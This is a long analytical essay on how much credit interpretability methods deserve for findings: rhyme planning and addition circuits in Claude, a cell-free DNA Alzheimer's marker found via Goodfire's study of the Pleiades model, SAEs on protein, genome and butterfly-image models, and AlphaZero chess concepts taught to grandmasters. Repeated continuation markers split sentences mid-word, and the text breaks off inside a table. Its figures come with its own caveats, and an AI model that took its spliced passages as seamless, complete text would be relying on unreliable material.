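Someone who sets out to show that a model doesn't plan might give planning a 10% chance, while someone who considers it one of several live hypotheses might give it 30%. Readers can't tell which is closer to what the team expected, because it published no dated prediction and its statements about its expectations all came out with the results or later. Lindsey and colleagues say that they did not formally preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison, and that their answer to whether they would have guessed the mechanisms is subjective. They started the analysis from the last word of the line, where improvisation would have happened, which fits their account. But a team that expected planning might well have started there too.

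For addition, there is even less evidence of what the team expected. The paper says that two things were unexpected, the overall structure and the variety of contexts in which the feature for a 6 plus a 9 is active, but it doesn't give the team's earlier expectations. The announcement mentions memorised tables and the school method as possibilities, but doesn't say which, if either, anyone on the team believed.

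Sincere recollections like these count for something, particularly since memory errors tend to make people think they had expected a result. Suppose half of all teams in this position really are surprised, 90% of the surprised ones say so in print, and 45% of the others say so too because surprise makes a better story. A published statement of surprise then raises the probability of real surprise from 50% to

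$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.45} \approx 67\%$$

A dated note predicting improvisation would be worth much more, because a team that expected planning would have had little reason to write one.

Even a perfect record would show only what one team thought. In another comment copied into the LessWrong thread, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, wrote that many researchers, including himself, had long believed that predicting the next word really well requires much more than that phrase suggests. He gave an example that the paper left out: to answer that someone who studies the stars is "an astronomer", a model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun, so training rewards it for working out the noun first. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the rhyme finding contradicted conventional wisdom "in at least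 some quarters". The LessWrong reader evidently did not share that conventional wisdom, but did not record a prediction either.

### Look-ahead before the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues describe earlier evidence of planning in language models as relatively limited, but it includes several parts of their finding:

- Koyena Pal and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, showed that the activations at one token can contain information about words several tokens later. Researchers could sometimes read out the later predictions with linear methods and change them by intervening.
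- Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine (2024) found no evidence of planning in small language models and tentative signs that larger ones rely more on look-ahead.
- Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that a chess-playing network represents its best future moves, and that these representations influence the move it makes now. Other groups had studied how networks learn to plan in the puzzle game Sokoban.
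- Nicky Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) found that activations on the line breaks between paragraphs contain information about the topic of the next paragraph.

By the end of 2024, a well-read researcher could have known that language models sometimes represent later words, that larger models probably do so more, and that line breaks are a good place to look. None of this work had shown a model holding several candidate rhymes at a line break and writing the line to suit one of them. The transcoder study identified specific candidate rhymes in a commercial model, and demonstrated their influence on the words leading up to the rhyme and control over the whole sentence.

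Lindsey and colleagues describe how a team could have tested the same idea without a transcoder. The team would have the model write many poems, then train a classifier to predict the last word of each line from the activations at the preceding line break. Finding the right location would not have required much insight, because a computer can try every token and layer in turn. The hard part is deciding to run the test. Lindsey and colleagues argue that having to guess what to test multiplies the work of testing, and that most of the work in their own method is done once, when researchers train the transcoder.

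The argument can be put as a formula. Let $F$ be the cost of building the transcoder and $g$ the cost of each finding made with it. Without it, a finding takes $n$ guesses that each cost $h$ to test. The transcoder has repaid its cost after $k$ findings if

$$F + kg < knh, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k > \frac{F}{nh - g}$$

Lindsey and colleagues say that a successful graph becomes clear in one to two hours. About one prompt in four gives a satisfying result, so a finding takes perhaps 8 hours of tracing. The other figures here are invented: 20 hours to validate each finding, 3,000 hours to build the transcoder, and, for the alternative, four guesses at 40 hours each. On these figures, the time spent building the transcoder is recovered after 23 findings. The announcement describes studies of ten behaviours, so the paper alone would not have recovered that time, but a laboratory that kept using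 the same transcoder for a year probably would. If the correct guess usually comes first, so that $n$ is 1, recovering the time takes 250 findings.

Rhyme planning may also suit this kind of tool unusually well. One commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that choosing "rabbit" is a discrete decision, which a sparse list of features represents well, while something like harmful intent is a diffuse impression of a whole text, which an SAE splits into many narrow pieces. This guess is testable, and it would explain why features worked here but did badly in Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts.

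Outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic has not released its weights, but they can look for the same mechanism in open models. Two months after the paper, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Goodfire's replication applied the method to a simple mechanism, so it isn't evidence about the rhymes. If an open model improvised its rhymes, that would limit the finding's generality without refuting it, since Lindsey and colleagues made claims only about examples from Claude, and earlier work had already found differences between small and large models.

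### Three accounts of addition in six months

Arithmetic had attracted much more attention. According to Neuronpedia, many papers had combined carefully designed probes with interventions to test hypotheses about addition and similar behaviours before researchers began tracing connections between features.

The work on arithmetic started with tiny networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Ziming Liu and colleagues (2022) found that such networks arrange numbers in a circle, and Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) explained how a network could add by rotating around it, a method later known as the Clock algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some networks use a different algorithm, which they called Pizza. In large pretrained models, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues (2023) located the main components responsible for arithmetic, and Tianyi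 Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed that wave-like patterns in how the models represent numbers are critical for addition.

Two accounts of how pretrained models do arithmetic came out shortly before Anthropic's. In October 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models use a "bag of heuristics". In their account, individual neurons recognise patterns in the inputs, such as a number falling in a certain range, and promote answers that fit, and their combined effect produces the correct answer. In February 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark claimed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm.

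The helix combines a number's size with its position on circles of several periods $T$, including 10 and 100:

$$a \;\mapsto\; \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 36 sits at 216 degrees, because only its last digit matters, and 59 sits at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after one full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles of 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. If the model reads every angle with an error of 10 degrees, the larger period is wrong by almost three units, but the smaller one still gives 5. The period-100 circle therefore supplies the rough size of the sum and the period-10 circle supplies its last digit, much like the two paths in Claude.

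The Anthropic researchers describe part of their work as replicating the view that models add by heuristics, and they see their paths as low- and high-precision versions of what Kantamneni and Tegmark had found. Their new results mostly concern how the heuristics connect. Their graphs show which heuristics feed which others, the interventions show that the two paths can be disturbed separately, and the citation example shows the model using the same parts outside arithmetic. They also found features for sums that begin with particular digits, which the helix doesn't describe well.

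Peng and colleagues' phrase is right only at a certain level of detail. Few people could have forecast a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", but a reader of Nikankin and colleagues could have forecast in late 2024 that Claude would add by combining several partial rules. Lindsey and colleagues make the same distinction for the rhymes, saying that even a correct guess about planning would not have predicted the route through comparison phrases. A more detailed description of a finding is harder to forecast and less likely to match anyone else's report, so a team can raise its apparent credit just by describing its result in more detail.

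### When several groups find something at once

Historians call it multiple discovery when separate groups reach the same result at about the same time, as Scheele and Priestley did with oxygen. It is useful evidence about counterfactual credit, because each independent finder shows what the world produced without the others. If other methods yield a finding at an average rate of $r$ per year, the probability that at least one of them does so within $t$ years is

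$$P(\text{found by other means within } t) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

Researchers using other methods produced two such accounts of addition, one in October 2024 and one in February 2025. If we count only the six months from October to March, the rate is four per year and the chance of at least one in a given year is 98%. If we count from May 2023, when Stolfo and colleagues published their study of pretrained models, the rate is about 1.1 per year and the chance is 66%. Both windows are defensible, but the short one inflates the rate because it begins at a discovery. With only two events, even the longer window gives a very rough estimate.

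The formula also assumes that the findings are independent, and these were not entirely so. Kantamneni and Tegmark built on the Clock algorithm, and Lindsey and colleagues cite both earlier accounts. Groups that read the same papers and have just gained access to the same models tend to have the same ideas. This doesn't undermine the conclusion that the result would have been found anyway, since the shared papers would have existed without the transcoder, but three papers from one line of work are weaker evidence for it than three independent papers.

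It is also unclear whether the groups found the same thing. Nikankin and colleagues present heuristics as an alternative to a single coherent algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the Clock is one such algorithm. They agree that models don't carry the one, but disagree about what to call the method models use instead. Neither group studied Anthropic's models. If the discovery is that language models add by unfamiliar methods, several groups made it independently, but if it is the particular circuit in Claude, only Anthropic did.

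Credit also depends on which tools the other groups used. If two groups had both found the addition paths with transcoders, neither group would have been essential, but the transcoder might have been. Nikankin and colleagues worked with ordinary neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark with a helix they had fitted to activations, so their results are evidence against the need for the tool as well as the team. On addition, the transcoder seems to deserve little credit for the general idea and a good deal for the connections.

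The lack of a simultaneous finding is harder to interpret. None of the earlier work that Lindsey and colleagues cite reports the rhyme mechanism, which suggests that the tool deserves more credit for this finding. But a group six months from the same result would probably have dropped its project when the paper came out on 27 March 2025, or reported its result as a replication. Publication also ended the chance of observing an independent discovery, since almost anyone who now examines a line break in a poem does so because they have heard about the rabbit example.

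## Alzheimer's markers and other findings from biological models

The rhyme and addition features describe how Claude works. When a model learns from DNA, proteins or photographs of animals, a feature may also reveal something about biology, which researchers can check against blood samples, databases or other specimens. Goodfire made the boldest such claim in January 2026, in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Prima Mente built the model and worked with Goodfire on the study. People from both companies wrote the paper, so neither company can assess the result independently.

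### From a DNA model to eleven measurements

Dying cells release DNA into the blood as short fragments called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools to form units called nucleosomes. About 147 base pairs (letters of DNA) wrap around each spool, and about 20 more link it to the next. Enzymes tend to cut between the spools, so the most common fragment in blood is about 167 base pairs long. Some letters also carry a chemical tag called a methyl group. The pattern of these tags, called methylation, differs between cell types.

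Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a DNA letter or a methyl tag. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes of the model. Goodfire studied the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente used blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease. It kept only DNA fragments from regions where methylation differs in cell types relevant to the disease. A second network combined Pleiades's activations into a summary of each region, then combined the summaries into a prediction for each person.

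Goodfire's team looked for the signal behind these predictions in four steps:

1. They trained probes (simple classifiers) to read biological properties from the last layer of Pleiades. Methylation and fragment length came through accurately, but the fragment's place in the genome less so.
2. They trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
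3. They plotted how the activations change with fragment length, which gave a U-shaped curve, and looked for lengths at which its bend was unusual.
4. They set Pleiades aside and built a logistic regression from explicit measurements. Seven statistics of fragment length, including the median and the share of fragments in certain size ranges, in each of 354 regions made 2,478 candidates. The team kept the 11 that came up in at least 90 of 100 random redraws of the training group.

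In the last step, the team replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions, to reduce differences between laboratory batches. The marker therefore captures which regions have unusually short or long fragments for that person, but not whether the person's fragments are short overall.

The test used 25 other people, from the OPTIMA cohort. The AUC here is the chance of ranking a patient above a healthy person.

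| Measurements in the classifier | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

### How far 25 people can support the marker

If 12 of the 25 people were patients and 13 were healthy, there would be 156 patient-healthy pairs to rank, and an AUC of 0.78 would mean ranking about 122 of them correctly. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.08. The lead over methylation is also uncertain. If the two estimates were independent, the gap between 0.78 and 0.55 would be about 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Both classifiers scored the same people, so a paired comparison might give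 a clearer answer.

The 100 redraws are weaker evidence than they seem, because each one samples from the same 81 people. A fluke strong enough to stand out in the full group will stand out in most of the redraws too. Only the OPTIMA result tests whether the 11 measurements are real. But OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, is also an Oxford project, so its result is weak evidence about patients elsewhere.

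Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease. It scored 0.51, which the team takes as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's. A classifier that had learned only quirks of the Oxford samples would also score about 0.5.

The third step shows how easily people can fit an explanation to a number they already know. Goodfire reports in one passage that the curve bends least around 167 base pairs, but in another it lists 167 among the lengths where the curve bends most. A reader who knows that 167 is special could take either pattern as evidence that the model has learned about nucleosomes.

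The largest gap, which the team acknowledges, is that fragment length might track the disease or something else that differed between the groups, such as how the blood was handled. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in their review, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can both change the distribution of fragment sizes. In healthy people, the share of short fragments rose half an hour after eating, but this change had reversed by two hours. If patients gave blood at a different time of day from the healthy volunteers, a classifier could pick up that difference.

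### What others had already reported

Goodfire acknowledges that researchers use fragment patterns to detect cancer. It claims novelty only for Alzheimer's, saying that nobody had explored these patterns systematically in that disease and that earlier work had tied it to methylation but not to fragment length.

The second statement is too strong, because Liu and colleagues had published a link between fragment size and Alzheimer's five months earlier. In their exploratory study, Alzheimer's patients had about the same total amount of cell-free DNA as healthy elderly people, but less at two of the usual fragment-size peaks, near 166 and 500 base pairs (p < 0.05 for each). Liu and colleagues called fragment patterns a potential diagnostic tool for the disease. They mention no difference at the peak between those two, so the finding may itself be partly a result of selection.

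Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, measured a median fragment length of 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). This doesn't contradict Goodfire, because two groups can have the same median while differing in which regions yield short fragments. But the simplest version of the idea, that patients' fragments are longer or shorter overall, had already failed a test.

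Outside Alzheimer's, fragment length was already a familiar marker. Liu and colleagues trace the term "fragmentomics" to a 2012 patent on shorter fragments in cancer patients, and describe its use in prenatal tests. Others had found altered lengths after strokes (*The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, 2020) and in diabetic kidney disease. The new parts of Goodfire's work seem to be the particular measurement, relative fragment length in selected regions, and its success on a second group of people. The phrase "novel class of biomarkers" is broader than that. The trade publication GEN repeated it without testing it. Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way.

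Fragment length may not be a separate signal from methylation. Liu and colleagues report that fragments with little methylation tend to be shorter, so a length marker could partly reflect methylation. The methylation classifier's poor score is evidence against this, but weak evidence, because its interval runs from 0.29 to 0.79.

### Whether a standard analysis would have found it

A laboratory that has sequenced cell-free DNA can usually determine the length of every fragment. The final classifier uses only these lengths and a few thresholds, with no SAE features or activations from Pleiades, and Goodfire notes that the thresholds agree with known nucleosome biology. In cancer research, the standard method DELFI already divides the genome into large sections, measures the share of short fragments in each and trains a classifier on the results. An analyst could have applied a similar method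 to the same 81 people.

Some evidence from before the finding supports the Prima Mente team's statement that they expected methylation to dominate. *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2024 review, calls methylation the most promising part of cell-free DNA for clinical use, and the team chose its regions for their methylation. This is better evidence of surprise than the researchers who reported planning in rhymes have for their finding. But methylation results had already been disappointing. Macías and colleagues found no single position in the genome where methylation differed significantly between patients and healthy people after correcting for multiple tests, and say that earlier studies of cell-free DNA had also found none.

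Without an SAE, a team would have had a fairly short list of properties to test. Liu and colleagues sort the measurable properties of cell-free DNA into ten families, such as mutations, methylation, fragment sizes and the sequences at fragment ends. A team that tested the ten in random order, at a week each, would finish testing fragment size after five and a half weeks on average. A team that knew the cancer literature would probably try it second or third. By this estimate, the SAE saved a matter of weeks, minus the time spent training and interpreting it.

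The SAE in particular deserves even less credit. Goodfire's probes had already shown that Pleiades represents both methylation and fragment length well, and researchers have to name a property before they can probe for it. If the work followed the order of the write-up, the team was considering fragment length before it ran the SAE. The SAE then helped the team decide which of the two properties mattered more. The team could have decided this by building a simple classifier from each property, as it later did.

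Goodfire's summary of its contribution, "interpretability as a tool for hypothesis triage", describes the work much better than the title does. A comparison to measure the value of triage would be easy to design. One analyst would get the nine features, another would get only the samples and the instruction "find out what separates patients from healthy people", and both would have the same number of weeks to build a classifier. The two classifiers would then be tested on the second group of people, which would need to be larger than OPTIMA's 25.

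### Proteins with missing labels and a model of genomes

Discoveries are easier to make with protein databases because their records are known to be incomplete. Elana Simon and James Zou's InterPLM (2024) applied SAEs to ESM-2, a protein model trained to fill in hidden amino acids, and compared the features with annotations in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known concepts such as binding sites, covering up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 single neurons matched known concepts, covering 15.

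Some features were also active in proteins that lacked the expected label. If a feature marks a motif (a short recurring pattern) in nearly every protein annotated with it, and is equally active in one protein without the annotation, the most likely explanation is a gap in the database. Simon and Zou checked such cases against other evidence, including InterPro, a larger database that recognises protein families from their sequences, but did not test the proteins in a laboratory.

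That check is good evidence that the label is correct, but poor evidence for counterfactual credit, because an older method had already found any motif that InterPro lists, even if the label was missing from Swiss-Prot. The SAE would deserve more credit for cases that no other database confirms, if they are true, but testing them requires an experiment, such as mutating the proposed binding site and measuring whether the protein still binds.

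InterPLM also reports many coherent features that match no annotation. A language model can label these, but as with text features, an accurate label may not teach a biologist anything.

Evo 2, an Arc Institute model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of life, poses a similar problem on a larger scale. Goodfire's researchers, who also contributed to the main paper on the model, analysed it in *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025). They found features that line up with the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, binding sites for the proteins that control genes, elements of protein structure, and prophages, which are viral genomes lodged in bacterial DNA. In each case, the evidence is agreement with existing annotations. That is a reason to believe that Evo 2 learned real biology from raw sequence, which is a finding about the model. The prophage feature would add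 to the list of known prophages only if it marked a region that the annotations leave out.

Biologists could check such a region with the programs they already use to find viral DNA. If the programs also identify it as viral, the problem is the same as with InterPro, and if they don't, someone has to decide whether the feature or the program is wrong. For bacteria, an experimenter can sometimes settle this by inducing the virus to leave the genome. For older remains that no longer form a working virus, there may be no decisive test.

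### Rediscovery as a substitute for discovery

Because of such difficulties, some researchers test their tools on facts that are already known. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* that nobody has the right answers against which to score a truly new finding. They therefore withheld known concepts from an SAE during training and measured how well its features recovered them. They describe the result as validating an instrument and leave new discoveries to future work.

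They began with ordinary photographs. A vision model called DINOv3 divides an image into patches and produces activations for each, and the SAE learned 16,384 features from 100 million patches. The test images came from another collection, ADE20K, where people had labelled every region as one of 151 classes, such as "person" or "toilet". For each class, the researchers picked the feature that best detected it and counted the class as recovered if that feature's average precision was at least 0.3. Average precision is high when the patches that activate a feature most strongly belong to the class.

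| Method | Mean average precision | Classes recovered out of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (clusters of similar patches) | 0.031 | 4 |
| PCA (main directions of variation) | 0.093 | 12 |
| SemiNMF (sums of non-negative parts) | 0.088 | 12 |
| Basic SAE | 0.224 | 40 |
| Improved SAE | 0.389 | 87 |

The class counts are the published shares converted to whole numbers. The SAE's lead over the older methods is large, but the comparison is uneven because the SAE had 16,384 features to match against each class, while PCA had 256 components. Beattie and colleagues also did not include an SAE with random directions, though such SAEs had done surprisingly well at matching concepts in language models. The underlying model also mattered a great deal. With a different vision model and the improved type of SAE, about 14 classes were recovered instead of 87, so a failed search may mean that the model had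 not learned the classes, not that the SAE was at fault.

The second test used photographs of fish. After training on about 56,000 images, the SAE had a good feature for seven of ten body parts that experts had marked on other images. It recovered common parts much more easily than rare ones, so it seems less likely to find rare traits that experts have overlooked.

The butterfly test came closest to a scientific question. Some subspecies of *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists tell them apart by small differences in wing pattern. Beattie and colleagues took each feature's strongest activation in each photograph and ranked features by how well these values separated the two species:

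$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of photographs of each species. $U$ counts the pairs, one photograph from each species, in which the first species has the higher value, so the fraction is an AUC. The selectivity is 0.9 if the first species is higher in either 95% or 5% of pairs, because the absence of a trait can distinguish a species as well as its presence.

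A co-author who knows these butterflies examined the top five features for each of three pairs of subspecies. In every pair, the highest-ranked feature matched a trait that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. Depending on the pair, three to five of the five features matched such a trait.

### What success on known answers implies

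Those percentages mean that between two and four of the 15 features matched no known trait. These features may respond to lighting or to how collectors pinned the specimens, or they may represent traits that nobody has described. A rediscovery test counts both as failures. A tool that found three unknown traits would therefore score worse than one that found three familiar ones, and tuning the SAE to raise its score would steer it away from new findings. The unmatched features deserve the closest look, and researchers could search for new traits by examining them on fresh specimens.

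The person who judges the features adds another bias towards the familiar. Someone who knows that hindwing rays differ will readily see rays in a cluster of highlighted patches, just as someone who knows about nucleosomes notices the number 167. The matches would be more trustworthy if an expert wrote down what each feature showed before learning which pair of subspecies it separated. Mixing in some randomly chosen features would show how often the expert finds a known trait in noise.

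The experiment did find one fact that was not in the records. The photograph that most strongly activated one of the top features was labelled *H. melpomene* but showed *H. erato*. Like a missing protein label, this was a database error that an expert could confirm by looking. SAEs may make this kind of discovery most reliably, because errors stand out against a pattern learned from thousands of correct examples.

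A method's failure to rediscover known traits is more informative than its success. A method that cannot find a fish's fins is unlikely to find a structure that ichthyologists have missed. A method that finds known traits will do as well on unknown ones only if they are about as easy to find, and they probably aren't, because people tend to find the easy ones first. Suppose a species has ten conspicuous traits and ten subtle ones. Biologists find 90% of the conspicuous traits and 20% of the subtle ones, and the SAE independently finds traits at the same rates.

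| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total | Found by the SAE, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to biologists | 9 | 2 | 11 | 8.5 (77%) |
| Unknown to biologists | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2.5 (28%) |

The SAE recovers 77% of what is known but only 28% of what is not, although its abilities are the same in both cases. The gap would shrink if the SAE and people missed different things. A similar objection applies to the planted links in the text experiments.

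Rediscovery also doesn't establish how much credit the SAE deserves. Biologists identified the wing traits over decades without one, so rediscovery could show at most how much faster an SAE might have produced the same list. Beattie and colleagues did not time an expert working from the photographs alone, or give them to a language model that accepts images.

An easy improvement is to score predictions against annotations added later. Protein researchers do this in a long-running competition called CAFA, in which teams predict the functions of proteins and the organisers score them months later against new experimental annotations. Researchers could test an SAE the same way by taking an old release of Swiss-Prot, listing the labels that the SAE's features indicate are missing, and counting how many of them curators have since added on experimental evidence. Running InterPro's models from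 the same date on the same proteins would provide a baseline.

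## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to find chess ideas that the best human players lacked and then teach them. This is harder than a rediscovery test, which rewards a tool for finding what experts already know. The study looked for these ideas inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

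Earlier work had mostly looked for familiar ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) showed that researchers can read many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's play that are absent from human play. They did not use an SAE, but their claim raises the same questions about novelty and credit as SAE-based claims do.

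### A direction that separates good lines from worse ones

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win. A search procedure then explores possible continuations and records how promising each one looks. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones.

Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of an inferior line. A concept is a list of numbers $v$, one for each activation, that solves

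$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the good line as in the bad one. As in the Lasso, minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ pushes most of them to zero. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local optimum. Setting every entry of $v$ to zero would satisfy the constraints as written, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin.

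Suppose a layer has only two activations, with values (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the inferior one. With a margin of 1, the constraints are $2v_1 \ge 1$ and $2v_1 - v_2 \ge 1$, and the smallest solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$. The concept is whatever the first activation represents.

AlphaZero's layers had up to 16,384 activations, so one pair of lines left many possible solutions. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down by adding inferior lines that branched off from the preferred one at later moves. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, and skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. To find advanced ideas, they started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about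 61% of the points.

### Filtering for ideas that are teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors described a single position or something familiar. The first filter tested whether another AI system, the student, could learn each concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which were other positions that satisfied its constraints. The student was an early snapshot of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

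The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both sets through AlphaZero's network and put the activations into two tables, with one row per position. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, turns each table into a list of directions at right angles to each other that describe how its rows vary. Let $u_i^h$ be the directions from the human games and $u_i^a$ those from AlphaZero's. With $k$ directions from each, the novelty score of a concept is

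$$N_k(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the part of the concept that the human directions fail to rebuild, and the second is the part that AlphaZero's directions fail to rebuild. Because the directions have length one and are at right angles, the score simplifies to

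$$N_k(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(v \cdot u_i^a)^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(v \cdot u_i^h)^2$$

For a $v$ of length one, the score is 0.15 if AlphaZero's directions capture 0.60 of its squared length and the human directions capture 0.45. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

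The filter compares a concept with a record of what grandmasters played, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of what was surprising. But the threshold is low, since any positive score passes. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's own games, so even a familiar idea would probably be easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's directions than from human ones. A 73% pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many textbook concepts pass when researchers extract them from the same games.

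The filter also measures what grandmasters play, which may differ from what they know. A player may understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero plays for the best move, while people also play to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

### Puzzles before and after an hour of study

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Each got three or four concepts that no other player saw, 13 in all. They worked at home in three phases:

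1. For two hours, they solved four puzzles per concept, choosing a move and writing down their thoughts.
2. For one hour, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines it had calculated.
3. For two hours, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

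| Player | Before | After | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

The journal's 6% gain for player 4 and the preprint's figure of 44% are both consistent with 7 out of 16. The "15" may be a misprint, but it hardly changes the total.

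The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation and the changes are whole numbers, these counts and this average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement. A cruder test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives weaker evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of gains on at least eight of the ten concepts that changed.

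### What the failures show

The first phase recorded what experts could do before they saw the answers. Without that record, a reader who looked at AlphaZero's moves could easily believe that any top player would have found them. One of the best players in the world looked for twelve of them and found none. Schut and colleagues could test four real experts instead of imagining a skilled person, as patent law does. They also didn't have to rely on comments the players made after seeing the solutions, such as that a move was "something new".

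A missed move does not prove that the player lacked the concept. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from a more advanced square, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved.

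Provoking a weakness is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* suggests that grandmasters often know a concept and see it in a position, but miss a critical move later in the line. If so, the players lacked AlphaZero's calculating power rather than its ideas. Their improvement on new puzzles is some evidence against this, because an hour of study is unlikely to make a grandmaster calculate much better. But after seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong, the players could have learned only to distrust natural moves, rather than a concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that top players are harder to prime in this way because they already search for non-obvious ideas.

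The scoring adds another ambiguity, because a player who picks a move as good as AlphaZero's gets no point. The preprint describes a puzzle with many viable moves, and a grandmaster who thought one of AlphaZero's choices was wrong in practice. After an hour with AlphaZero's lines, players may be better at guessing which of several good moves it prefers, which would raise their scores without improving their chess. Using a strong engine to score each answer by how much it worsens the position would remove this problem. Outsiders can't do that for the original answers, because Schut and colleagues kept them private to protect the players.

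### The missing comparison group

Because there were four players and each was taught a different set of concepts, chance differences in puzzle difficulty can also affect the results. *StudentBench* (2026), which compared human and AI tutors, addressed this problem by randomizing which test form students took before the lesson and which they took after, and by including students who had no tutor. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but they didn't use any puzzle before teaching for one player and after teaching for another.

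The lack of a comparison group matters most for credit. The researchers had included one when the student was a program, but not when the students were people. For people, several groups would be informative, and each would isolate a different part of the gain:

| What the group studies for an hour | What the concept group's lead over it would measure |
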